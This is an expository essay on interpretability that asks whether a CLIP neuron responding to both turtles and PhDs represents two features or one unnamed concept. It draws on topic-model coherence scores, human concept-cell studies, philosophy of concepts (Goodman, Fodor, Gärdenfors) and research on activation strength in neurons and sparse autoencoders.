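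Mimno and colleagues also found a way to detect many of these faults by counting. Their coherence score adds up, over all pairs of a topic's top words,

log[(D(v, w) + 1) / D(w)],

where w is the more probable word of the pair, D(w) is the number of documents that contain it, and D(v, w) is the number that contain both words. The score is low if the top words rarely occur together. One chained topic in the study combined aging with diseases of the blood. "Aging" appears in 487 documents, and just over 50 of these also contain "lifespan", so this pair contributes about −2.2. No document contains both "aging" and "globin", a blood protein, so that pair contributes log(1/487), or about −6.2. The only connection is the common word "human", which appears with "aging" in 138 documents and with "globin" in 27.

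The score agreed fairly well with the experts, who called only one of the 20 lowest-scoring topics good. But it measures how often words occur together, and words for different concepts can occur together often. For example, the experts rated one of the 20 highest-scoring topics bad because it combined "cortex", a part of the brain, with "fmri", a method of scanning it.

The Hacker News commenter described loosely related ideas that don't add up to a coherent concept, which is close to a chained topic. If the turtle neuron is like this, some third subject should go with both turtles and PhDs. The neuron would then have a systematic basis in the captions, even though "turtle and PhD" is not a concept. If it is more like an intruded topic, with two sets of pictures joined arbitrarily, then turtles and PhDs aren't even loosely related, and the commenter's description overstates their connection.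 The experts found the two faults about equally often in the output of a program designed to find topics, so calling the neuron a topic feature does not tell us whether its subjects are related.

To help decide between candidates for the third subject, researchers could count how often each one appears with both turtles and PhDs in a large public collection of captioned pictures, used as a substitute for CLIP's training data. A rare and specific link, such as a university with a turtle mascot, would be stronger evidence than a common one, because a word like "human" links almost any two subjects.

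Unlike a topic in a topic model, which is a unit by design, a CLIP neuron may be part of several patterns that extend across the layer. Even a clear chain of associations from turtles to PhDs would therefore not rule out two separate features.

### How different are concept cells?

The commenter used the turtle neuron to argue that CLIP's neurons are not like concept cells in the human brain. That argument holds only if the things a concept cell responds to are more closely related than the things a CLIP neuron responds to.

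The best-known evidence comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to find the source of their seizures. The patients first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a second session, they saw three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

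The researchers recorded units, which are series of electrical spikes that software separates from the rest of the signal. A unit may come from one neuron (a single unit) or from several that the software couldn't tell apart (a multi-unit). Of the 993 units recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures shown. Fifty-one responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. One unit, tested with 87 pictures, fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, and for her written name. A third responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House.

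Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of these were multi-units, which could be mixtures of neurons with one subject each, so only two of the 30 single units in the group clearly had two subjects. This is probably an undercount, because the second sessions covered only 14 people or objects on average, and a neuron's other subjects would usually not have been among them. People who study CLIP, by contrast, can search through millions of images. Quian Quiroga and colleagues similarly argue that if each cell responded to just one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find that thing in a short session, so each cell may well represent more than one class of images.

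For this reason the researchers did not claim to have found grandmother neurons. In the *Quanta* article *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories*, Quian Quiroga says he is "very against this view". According to the same article, his team later assumed that people distinguish about 20,000 concepts, and estimated that millions of cells respond to each concept and that each cell may respond to dozens of concepts, which are often related. The neurobiologist Florian Mormann says there that a Harry Potter cell might also fire for Gandalf, for a wand, or for "old men in gowns with beards", which together make up a loose topic.

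De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, tested whether the subjects that activate the same cell are usually related. They examined 261 units, from 49 patients, that had responded to more than one picture. They scored how closely two subjects were associated by comparing the number of web pages that mentioned both with the numbers that mentioned each. Pairs of subjects that activated the same unit had higher scores than other pairs. Visual similarity and familiarity didn't explain the result. It also held, at least for single units, among subjects within one category, such as actors. A smaller group of patients rated the associations themselves. In one of these patients, a neuron fired for three relatives and for two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives.

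The effect is real but modest. A neuron that responded to one subject had about a 4% chance of also responding to a strongly associated one and about a 1% chance of responding to a weakly associated one. If a session had nine other pictures strongly associated with the neuron's subject and 90 weakly associated, the neuron would respond on average to 0.36 strongly associated pictures and 0.9 weakly associated ones, so most of its extra subjects would look unrelated. The true share of unrelated subjects may be much lower, because these counts are invented and web pages miss private associations. But De Falco and colleagues' statement that a neuron's subjects are "typically related" describes a tendency, and many individual neurons could still have pairings that an outsider can't explain.

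Some of those pairings can start out arbitrary. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, showed 14 patients composite pictures of a person in front of an unrelated landmark. One neuron had responded to a member of the patient's family but not to the Eiffel Tower. After the patient had seen the two together once, the neuron's response to the tower alone rose from 3.6 to 7.6 spikes per second, while its average response to other landmarks fell. Of 51 units that responded to a picture before learning, 21 began to respond to the picture paired with it. De Falco and colleagues suspect that few such changes last, because neurons rarely respond to both items in a long-familiar pair. Still, a neuron that responds to a relative and the Eiffel Tower would seem as strange as one that responds to turtles and PhDs to somebody who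 hadn't seen the composite pictures.

Associative responses also occur with smells. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron that responded to the smell of liquorice, a picture of it and its written name. The same neuron also responded to the smell of anise, which liquorice sweets often contain.

Whether concept cells appear to have one subject also depends on how researchers define them. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reserves the term for units that respond to exactly one of the pictures shown and to its written name. Of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 met this standard. This definition excludes any unit that responds to two people, however closely related they are. Under the same rule, CLIP's Barack Obama neuron would probably not qualify, because it also fires for Michelle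 Obama.

In CLIP, a neuron responds more weakly to associated stimuli than to its main subject, whereas human cells seem to behave more like switches. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* reports that most neurons that responded to several subjects, usually associated ones, showed no difference in firing between them. Equal responses to turtles and PhDs would therefore show that neither response is a weak side effect of the other, but not that the subjects are unrelated, since equal responses in the human brain often go with related subjects.

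A human neuron's response can also change with what the person is doing. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of them fired, after a delay, for a picture of something other than their usual subject, but only when the task required comparing it with that subject. Some neurons could therefore appear to respond to a second subject because the patient is thinking of the first. De Falco and colleagues consider this unlikely for their recordings, because the responses began after about 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 in an earlier study of recall. CLIP doesn't have this problem, because a trained network gives the same activation whenever it processes the same image.

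Concept cells and CLIP's neurons may also have different functions. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe concept cells as building blocks of memory for personal experiences, and contrast them with the more distributed, often hierarchical representations of general knowledge in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. CLIP stores no personal experiences, and its region neurons form a rough hierarchy from the whole world down to the US West Coast, so the neocortex may be the better comparison. If it is, a mismatch with concept cells is weak evidence about whether CLIP's neurons represent concepts.

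CLIP's neurons and concept cells both fire for associated things, so associative firing alone does not distinguish them. Responding to two seemingly unrelated subjects would not distinguish them either, because the subjects might be connected in a way that isn't obvious. If a neuron in a patient's brain responded to turtles and PhDs, researchers could ask whether the patient had kept a turtle while writing a thesis. For CLIP, they would have to look for the connection in pictures and captions.

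## The view that it could be one concept without a human name

If the turtle-and-PhD neuron represents a single concept without a name, it seems incoherent only because nobody has the vocabulary to describe it.

One reply to Lawrence Chan's argument about polysemanticity shows how this could happen. Suppose that part of a network tracks the entropy of a gas, roughly a measure of how many ways its molecules could be arranged. A researcher who understands temperature but has never studied entropy sees the activation rise when the gas warms, and also when two different gases mix at a constant temperature. The researcher concludes that the activation stands for two unrelated things, warming and mixing, although it tracks a single quantity. Chan had counted such cases among computations that mix natural quantities, like his multiplication example, but he agreed that the observer's ignorance was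 the more central point.

The physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word "entropy" in 1865, so earlier physicists would have been in much the same position as this researcher. Human words reflect what people have needed to talk about, while CLIP's training rewards any distinction that helps match pictures with captions, and some of those distinctions may have no name. Human languages also divide things up differently from one another. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, so a Russian speaker could reasonably say that the English word "blue" covers two colours.

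A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things might therefore represent one concept. It is much harder to show that a particular neuron does, because someone could defend any grouping in the same way.

### Do networks have concepts that people lack?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different instances or contexts. Dogs and the colour red count as concepts, and so could a unit of information with no natural description in human language. The survey cites two earlier works for the idea of such machine-specific concepts.

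*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), argues that people should invent new words for machine concepts. It assumes that human and machine concepts differ, but it gives examples from games. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general pattern unknown to people may have motivated the move, though nobody has yet identified it. Chess provides better evidence, because Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. There would have been little to teach if the concepts had been arbitrary collections of positions.

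One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always describe a new concept at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think the descriptions would often be cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is every time one mentioned it. On this account, people may still be able to understand a concept that has no name, and the turtle neuron might have a good explanation that takes a paragraph.

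The other work that Barez and colleagues cite is *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took about 210,000 words from news sentences and sorted them into 1,000 clusters by their activations in the final layer of BERT, a language model. Three annotators judged 279 of the clusters, with the original sentences for reference. They found 243 (87.1%) meaningful and the other 36 not. Dalvi and colleagues think it plausible that BERT learns relations between words that people cannot comprehend.

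This is weak evidence for machine-specific concepts. People could describe the clusters that the researchers present as novel, such as one for decimal numbers that stand for percentages and another for those that stand for money. Only the 36 other clusters could be concepts that people lack, and some of those may be accidents, since the method produces 1,000 clusters whether or not there are 1,000 concepts.

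The study does show that a fixed vocabulary can mislead. Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with standard sets of categories. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, capitalisation matched 23%, and every other set matched less than 10%. Yet annotators who could invent their own labels made sense of most of the clusters they saw. One cluster included "Granny", "Aunt", "Maid" and "housekeeper", which are all roles that BERT's training text associates with women, though the cluster seems at first to mix relatives with jobs.

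An experiment with Google's language models comes closer to a connection that only machines recognise. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to the vocabulary of a small model called Gemma. They trained only the list of numbers that represents this word, until using the word to describe the kind of answer they wanted produced single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini, a different model, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

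Brevity is a familiar idea, so the experiment found a strange association rather than a new concept. The two models also come from the same company and may have learned the association from similar data. Still, a pairing that looked like a mistake in one model correctly predicted how another would behave. A similar result for the turtle neuron would be good evidence that it represents one concept.

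The same researchers tested how well English could replace seven of these invented words. On average, the invented words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the target answers. Longer descriptions written by Gemma closed 83%, but the best single synonym closed only 39%. For one behaviour, frequent use of the word "like", even the long description closed only 32%. People had chosen all seven behaviours, so none was alien, but a single English word was usually a poor substitute.

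### Why almost anything could count as a concept

If a concept doesn't need a human name, some other standard has to exclude arbitrary groupings. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. A human concept is a set that people pick out, and the set of inputs that activate a neuron is also a concept. By this definition, every neuron has one concept and is polysemantic only relative to the human vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also cite Nick Cammarata, who helped study the cat-and-car neuron and argued that neurons that look polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern.

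Defining concepts as sets is useful for measurement, because researchers can count the inputs that belong to a neuron's set but not to the human concept's set. But under this definition every set counts as a concept, and 100 pictures have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, almost all of them meaningless.

Barez and colleagues define a concept more strictly, requiring it to be distinct and reusable. However, a trained network applies the same weights to a neuron's output every time, so on a loose reading every neuron carries a reusable unit of information. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing those responses affects behaviour associated with both. This definition doesn't settle whether turtles and PhDs are two distinct concepts or two instances of one. They acknowledge that labels can reflect subjective choices and that several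 descriptions can fit the same evidence.

Philosophers faced this problem long before anyone examined the neurons of image models.

### Grue and the choice of vocabulary

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

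"Grue" seems artificial because its definition joins two colours with an "or". Goodman pointed out that this depends on the words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" means the reverse, blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would find "green" artificial, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

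The plus sign in "turtle+PhD" therefore doesn't prove that the neuron combines two things. Another vocabulary might have one word for everything that activates the neuron and need a longer definition for "turtle". Goodman's point about evidence also applies. Suppose that, in a million pictures, only turtles and PhDs activate the neuron strongly. If none of the pictures shows a sundial, this result fits the label "turtles, PhDs and sundials" as well as it fits "turtles and PhDs".

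Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a record of use in successful predictions, such as "green" over "grue". That can't help with a concept that has never had a name. His idea that members of a good category support predictions about each other is more useful here. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect that the next piece will too, but the fact that turtles lay eggs gives us no reason to expect people with doctorates to. If turtles and PhDs belong to one concept in CLIP, learning something about one should help us predict something about the other, perhaps how people caption the pictures.

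### The disjunction problem

A list of everything that activates a neuron may include things that activate it by mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed this in the 1980s as the disjunction problem. According to a simple causal theory, a mental state means whatever causes it. Horses cause people to think "horse", but a cow on a dark night sometimes does too. The theory implies that the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night" and that the person who saw the cow made no mistake. A better theory has to explain how the thought can mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong.

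The turtle neuron might mean "turtle or PhD", in which case both responses are correct. It might mean "turtle" and respond to PhDs by mistake, or mean "PhD" and respond to turtles by mistake. It could also mean something broader that covers both. The pictures that activate it are consistent with all of these meanings.

Fodor's answer was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but correct uses do not depend on mistakes. Cows would not cause the thought "horse" if horses did not cause it, whereas horses would still cause it even if cows never did. Researchers could look for the same asymmetry in CLIP by disabling the connections behind one response and checking whether the other survives:

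| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Without the turtle response, the PhD response disappears, but not the reverse | The neuron means "turtle" and PhDs are mistakes |
| Each response survives without the other | Two features share the neuron |
| Losing either response removes both | Both depend on something shared, as they would if they were one concept |

Fodor's condition concerns what would happen if a causal connection did not hold. There are many ways to break a causal connection in a network, and they might give different results. A shared dependence could also be trivial, for example if a neuron responded to both Philadelphia and the Philippines only because both names contain the letters "Phil".

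### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric standard for natural concepts in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He represents things as points in a space where similar things lie close together. A colour's position, for example, depends on its hue, saturation and brightness. He holds that a natural concept is a convex region, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members. If two shades are red, so are the shades between them. A category of red and green without the shades in between would not be a natural concept.

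In a space based on how similar things look to people, turtles and PhDs would probably lie far apart, with many other things between them. If the neuron didn't respond to those things, it would fail Gärdenfors's test. But the result depends on the dimensions of the space. If one dimension were the time taken to finish a journey or a project, turtles and PhDs might be close together on it.

It would be easy to run the test on the numbers that the neuron itself receives, but the neuron would always pass. A neuron like those in CLIP outputs max(0, w · x + b), where x is the list of numbers it receives, w holds its weights and b is a constant. It is active when w · x + b is above zero. The inputs that satisfy this condition form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that x and y both activate the neuron. Any point between them has the form λx + (1 − λ)y, with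 λ between 0 and 1, and

w · (λx + (1 − λ)y) + b = λ(w · x + b) + (1 − λ)(w · y + b) > 0.

So every point between the turtle and PhD inputs activates the neuron too. Zhang and colleagues note that the active region of such a unit is convex, though the real inputs inside it need not form a convex set.

For example, suppose somebody builds a neuron that receives a turtle score and a PhD score and outputs max(0, turtle score + PhD score − 0.5). The output is 0.5 for a turtle, with scores (1,0), for a PhD, with scores (0,1), and for the halfway point (0.5,0.5). The active region is convex, although the designer only joined two unrelated scores with an "or". Convexity here follows from how neurons work, so it cannot be evidence for a concept.

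(The guarantee applies to one position in the picture. A CLIP neuron has many positions, and the set of inputs that activate it in at least one of them need not be convex. That results from pooling the positions and has no bearing on whether turtles and PhDs belong together.)

In a space with 2,560 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any group of pictures from the rest of a collection of up to 2,561, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. With such a boundary, no picture outside the group lies between its members, so any grouping, however odd, would pass a test with a few hundred pictures.

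Convexity is informative only if researchers choose the similarity space without looking at the neuron, and only if that space has few enough dimensions for some pictures to lie between turtles and PhDs. Human similarity judgements would supply such a space, but a machine-specific concept could fail the test simply because people don't see the similarity. A space taken from another network, trained on different pictures, would allow a fairer test. If turtles and PhDs formed a compact, convex region there as well, it would be harder to dismiss the pairing as an accident of CLIP's training.

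### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), a more recent philosophy paper, addresses neural networks directly. It sets three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part's activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information in its task. It must also be possible for the activations to misrepresent, by indicating the property when it is absent.

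A researcher who looked only for the most reliable description of what activates the neuron would keep adding items to a list. Suppose that half of the pictures that strongly activate the neuron show turtles and half show PhDs. Given a strong activation, the probability is 50% for "a turtle" and 50% for "a PhD", but 100% for "a turtle or a PhD". Adding another item to the list can never lower that probability.

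The requirement of use limits this view, because if the rest of CLIP used the activation only to match turtle captions, the neuron would arguably represent turtles, whatever else activated it. The requirement of possible error rules out adding every unexpected picture to the label, because then the neuron could never be wrong and no evidence could refute the label.

Harding's conditions do not exclude "turtle or PhD", though. The neuron could carry information about whether a picture shows either subject, the network could use that information, and the neuron's response to a ladder could be an error. Meeting all three conditions therefore does not show that the neuron represents a unified concept.

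### Predictions that separate a concept from a list

The remaining question is when one rule explains a neuron better than a list does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect criteria from the philosophy of science for choosing between explanations of neural networks. They favour simple explanations, explanations that connect separate observations, and explanations that succeed on data nobody had seen when they were proposed. They also want an explanation to be hard to vary. In their definition, this means that no small edit to an explanation E improves

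log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability of the data according to the explanation and k(E) is its complexity.

This trade-off shows why two subjects are too few. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each subject in a list adds 10 bits of complexity, while a single rule takes a long sentence to state and has a complexity of 50 bits. If both fit the data equally well, the list "turtle, PhD" is preferable because its complexity is only 20 bits. The list and the rule are equally complex at five subjects, and the rule is simpler from the sixth onwards. With only turtles and PhDs, even a correct rule could be less preferable than the list unless it was very short or fitted the pictures better. Finding more subjects that activate the neuron would help the nameless-concept view more than another theory about turtles and PhDs would.

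Complexity also depends on vocabulary, as Goodman's example suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the length of an explanation relative to background knowledge, so a concept without a name starts at a disadvantage because it has to be defined. But it only has to be defined once, and after that a single new word can stand for it in every prediction. If the concept is useful, the successful predictions should eventually make up for the long definition.

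The entropy example shows what such a success would look like. "Warming or mixing" and "entropy" predict the same activations for everything the researcher has seen. But when a gas spreads into an empty container without warming up or mixing with anything, only the entropy rule predicts a higher activation. Unlike the list "warming or mixing", the entropy rule also predicts how much warming has the same effect as a given amount of mixing. If equal amounts of helium and argon mix at the same temperature and pressure, entropy rises by R ln 2 per mole, where R is the gas constant. Heating the same gases at constant volume raises it by (3/2)R ln(T₂/T₁), where T₁ and T₂ are the starting and final temperatures. Heating them from 300 to about 476 kelvin should therefore raise the activation by as much as mixing them did.

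A proposed rule for the turtle neuron should identify new subjects that activate it, as the sleekness test that AISafety.info describes would have done for the cat-and-car neuron. It should also predict which turtles and PhDs fail to activate the neuron, since "turtle or PhD" gives no reason to expect exceptions. Researchers would have to state the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise they could adjust it to fit each new picture until it was only a list.

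The new pictures also need to differ from the ones that suggested the rule. Zhang and colleagues found an example in Gemma, where one sparse autoencoder unit seemed to stand for words that begin with "b". A rule for it scored 0.93 on words held back for testing, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The unit also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and the researchers concluded that it tracked something closer to a letter near the start of a word. The first test was too narrow to show that the label was only close to the real pattern.

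Not every grouping follows a rule. Zhang and colleagues also examined words that activate two units at once. A unit for forms of "add" and a unit for verbs about sorting overlapped on words such as "add", "insert" and "delete", a recognisable group of editing operations. A simple rule fitted 31% of such overlaps well. Some of the others had no apparent meaning, even though the units were often active together.

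A nameless concept may be hard to state as a rule, but people might still learn it from examples, as the grandmasters did. Researchers could show volunteers pictures that activate the turtle neuron and pictures that do not, and then ask them which new pictures would activate it, including pictures of subjects they had not seen in training. If the neuron represents only "turtle or PhD", the volunteers should recognise new turtles and new PhDs but do no better than chance on anything else. Better-than-chance guesses about other subjects would suggest that they had learned something that "turtle" and "PhD" leave out.

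## What strong and weak activations show

Before volunteers could learn the turtle neuron's pattern from pictures, someone would have to decide how strongly a picture must activate the neuron to count as an example. On the topic view, weak activations, such as the morning neuron's response to breakfast, are part of what a neuron represents. If two features share the neuron, many of its weak activations may be side effects of other features. If the neuron represents a concept without a name, the examples people haven't noticed may be among the pictures that activate it moderately. Labels rarely help with this decision, because people usually write them after looking at the strongest activations.

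### Sorting images into bands

Goh and colleagues argue that understanding a neuron requires looking at its full range, including images that barely activate it. They did this for a few CLIP neurons, using images of the same kind as CLIP's training data:

1. They divided the range between the neuron's lowest and highest values into bands of equal width.
2. They went through the images until they had a fixed number for each band. Filling the most extreme bands meant checking millions of images.
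3. A person sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron.
4. For each band, they plotted the share of images in each category.

The researchers measured activation in standard deviations from zero because the raw numbers have an arbitrary scale. They recorded the values before the ReLU, so some are negative.

Hiding the activations keeps the labeller from seeing Trump in an image just because it comes from the top band. The researchers' expectations still have an influence, because they chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, labelled more than 1,500 images for these plots, and the article mentions no second labeller checking his judgements.

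The researchers labelled about 650 images for the Donald Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

The strongest negative values came from subjects such as Nicki Minaj, the video game Fortnite and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers took the top ten search results for each topic without checking their activations first. These images reliably gave values of roughly −3 to −6. The ReLU sets all these values to zero, the same as for a picture with no connection to Trump.

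The East Africa neuron's responses changed more abruptly with activation strength. Among more than 400 labelled images, the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national associations, including maps and mobile phone companies. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that the apparent ethnicity of a person in any picture is weak evidence about a region, whereas flags are rarer but give strong evidence. Someone who saw only the strongest images could call this a neuron for East African countries and miss that it usually responds to people's appearance.

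### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a neuron's activations in which its supposed subject is present. Recall is the share of pictures of that subject that activate the neuron. A band plot shows precision at each activation level but gives little information about recall, because weak activations are much more common than strong ones.

Suppose that activations become ten times rarer for every five units. Images at level 5 then outnumber images at level 25 by 10,000 to 1. A million activations would be distributed like this:

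| Activation | Number of images |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 900,000 |
| 5 to 10 | 90,000 |
| 10 to 15 | 9,000 |
| 15 to 20 | 900 |
| 20 to 25 | 90 |
| Above 25 | 10 |

In this example, a label based on the top band describes one activation in 100,000. That rate is invented, but the steep decline is realistic, since Goh and colleagues report that activations tend to become exponentially rarer as they get stronger.

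Now suppose that nine of the ten images in the top band show turtles, and that another 4,500 turtles are in the bottom band. Precision in the top band is 90%, but that band contains only nine of at least 4,509 turtles, or at most 0.2%. The plot would probably not show any of the turtles in the bottom band, because they make up 0.5% of its images and a sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing none.

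The remedy is to start from the category instead. Goh and colleagues searched the web for photographs of several well-known people giving a speech at a microphone, removed those without a clear view of the face, and compared the median activation for each person. The search engine may return unrepresentative pictures, but the method would suit the turtle neuron because it doesn't depend on how common the two subjects are. If CLIP's data contained ten times as many PhDs as turtles and both activated the neuron equally, a band plot would show ten PhDs for every turtle, and the turtles could look like occasional errors by a neuron for PhDs.

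### Are the weak activations important?

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues measured precision automatically in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They used a sparse autoencoder to study a small language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few units, called latents, from a large dictionary. One latent responded to Arabic script. The researchers used a formula, rather than human labels, to estimate how much more likely each piece of text was to appear in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole.

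Arabic script made up 25% of the text on which the latent was barely active, 98% of the text on which its activation was above 5, and 81% across all activation levels. Only 0.13% of the training data was Arabic script, so even text that barely activated the latent was about 190 times as likely to be Arabic script as training text in general.

The formula could also be wrong. For a latent that responded to DNA sequences, many weak activations counted as errors, but the formula missed DNA written with spaces or punctuation. Recall was also imperfect, since the Arabic latent did not fire for "al-", the Arabic word for "the", in any of five random examples. A different latent fired there instead.

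Bricken and colleagues considered the strong activations more important. In their one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so they also weighted each activation by its size. By this measure, most of the Arabic latent's total activation came from Arabic text. In the invented table above, activations over 5 are a tenth of all activations by number but account for about a third of the total activation. The ten strongest still account for only about one part in 8,000.

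Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that strong activations accounted for little of neurons' effect on an image classifier. They set each neuron of ResNet50 to zero in turn and measured the change in the network's accuracy and error on 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

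The two results are compatible because, although each of the top 100 images mattered about eight times as much as an average image, there were 49,900 others. Oikarinen and Weng also added up the sizes of the changes regardless of whether the neuron had helped or hurt, so a neuron that disturbed the network's answers at random would score as high as one that carried useful information. Their figures show that weak activations affect the output, but they don't show that those activations have a meaning.

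In some cases, though, the weaker activations had a clear subject of their own. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron that responds to snow and skiing when its activation is high and to dog-like animals when it is lower. Someone who saw only the images that activate it most would think it was a winter sports neuron. Another neuron in the same layer responds to different types of birds at different activation levels, so a single label could cover them all.

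Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether examples at each level have anything recognisable in common. They showed people four texts that activated a latent to a similar degree and one that did not activate it. People found the odd one out 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the activations were among the strongest, they found it 78% of the time. Language models also did worse with weaker activations, but still did clearly better than chance.

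A variant of the test used five texts that all activated the latent, one of them at a different level from the other four. If latents simply detected whether something was present, the odd one out should be hard to find. If they measured a quantity, the odd one out should be easy to find when the levels were far apart, whether it was weaker or stronger than the rest. The results fitted neither prediction. A language model found one weak example among four of the strongest 51% of the time, but one strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

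Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not both monosemantic and simple detectors. The asymmetry could arise if strong examples resemble each other and weak ones vary. A weak example would then stand out among strong ones, while a strong example would be hard to spot among weak ones because each of them would also look out of place.

### Does each concept have its own range?

The snow-and-dog neuron suggests that a neuron might represent different concepts at different activation strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim about language models. If the same were true of CLIP, the turtle neuron could mean "turtle" at one activation level and "PhD" at another, and later layers could in principle use this neuron alone to tell the two apart.

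Haider and colleagues ran texts with known categories, such as sports and business news, through several models. For each neuron and category, they calculated the mean activation μ and the standard deviation σ, and assigned the category the range μ ± 2.5σ. They report that the activations for each category form a bell curve, and that the curves for different categories overlap little in the neurons most active for those categories.

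Their own measurements give only partial support to this. They compared the activations for every pair of categories and recorded how much each pair overlapped:

| Model and texts | Pairs with under 25% overlap | Pairs with over 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, encyclopedia topics | 86% | 4% |
| BERT, news | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2, news | 23% | 24% |
| Llama, news | 18% | 28% |
| Llama, emotions | 4% | 42% |

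The evidence that a neuron's activation ranges separate concepts is strongest for BERT, which had extra training on classification tasks that rewards a model for keeping categories apart. GPT-2 also had extra training, but its news categories overlapped much more. Llama had no extra training, and for emotions it had about ten times as many pairs with heavy overlap as with light overlap. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges do not fully separate the concepts, and they show one GPT-2 neuron whose activations for all four news categories overlap completely.

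The bell curves are not strong evidence for the claim either. A sum of many small influences tends to have a bell-shaped distribution whether or not it represents anything. The ranges are also wide. If two categories have the same σ and their means are 2σ apart, about 69% of one category's activations fall inside the other's range.

The researchers also looked at texts from different parts of a neuron's activation range. One Llama neuron was associated with science and technology, and they describe the texts at the bottom of its range as closer to world news and sport. But those texts included two science news articles, one about a supercomputer and one about changing a gene to produce marathon runners. The language model that labelled the texts knew which part of the range each came from, whereas Cammarata did not have that information when he labelled CLIP's images.

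An experiment on the model's behaviour gives the claim some support. Haider and colleagues tried to make Llama fail on one news category by setting 30% of its neurons to zero, which also reduced its accuracy on the other categories by 66 percentage points. Setting each neuron to zero only when its activation was in the target category's range reduced accuracy on the target just as much, but the loss on the other categories fell to 48 points. The ranges therefore carry some information about the category, but far too little to isolate it.

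Three of the same researchers helped to measure this in another model, Gemma, for *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026). The study scored each neuron from 0, if its activations were distributed identically for every category, to 1, if its activations for different categories did not overlap at all. Gemma's neurons averaged 0.37 for four news categories. Squaring the score gives the share of information a neuron supplies, so a neuron with the average score would supply about 13% of the information needed to identify the category.

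Even well-separated ranges can mislead when a subject is rare. Suppose that a neuron's activation averages 10 for pictures of turtles and 4 for other pictures, both with a standard deviation of 2, and that one picture in 1,000 shows a turtle. Although an activation of 10 is very unusual for other pictures, a picture with that activation has only about an 8% chance of showing a turtle, because other pictures are so much more common. At 14 the chance is 97%. Haider and colleagues avoid this problem by using collections in which every text belongs to one of a few categories, whereas CLIP's pictures can show almost anything.

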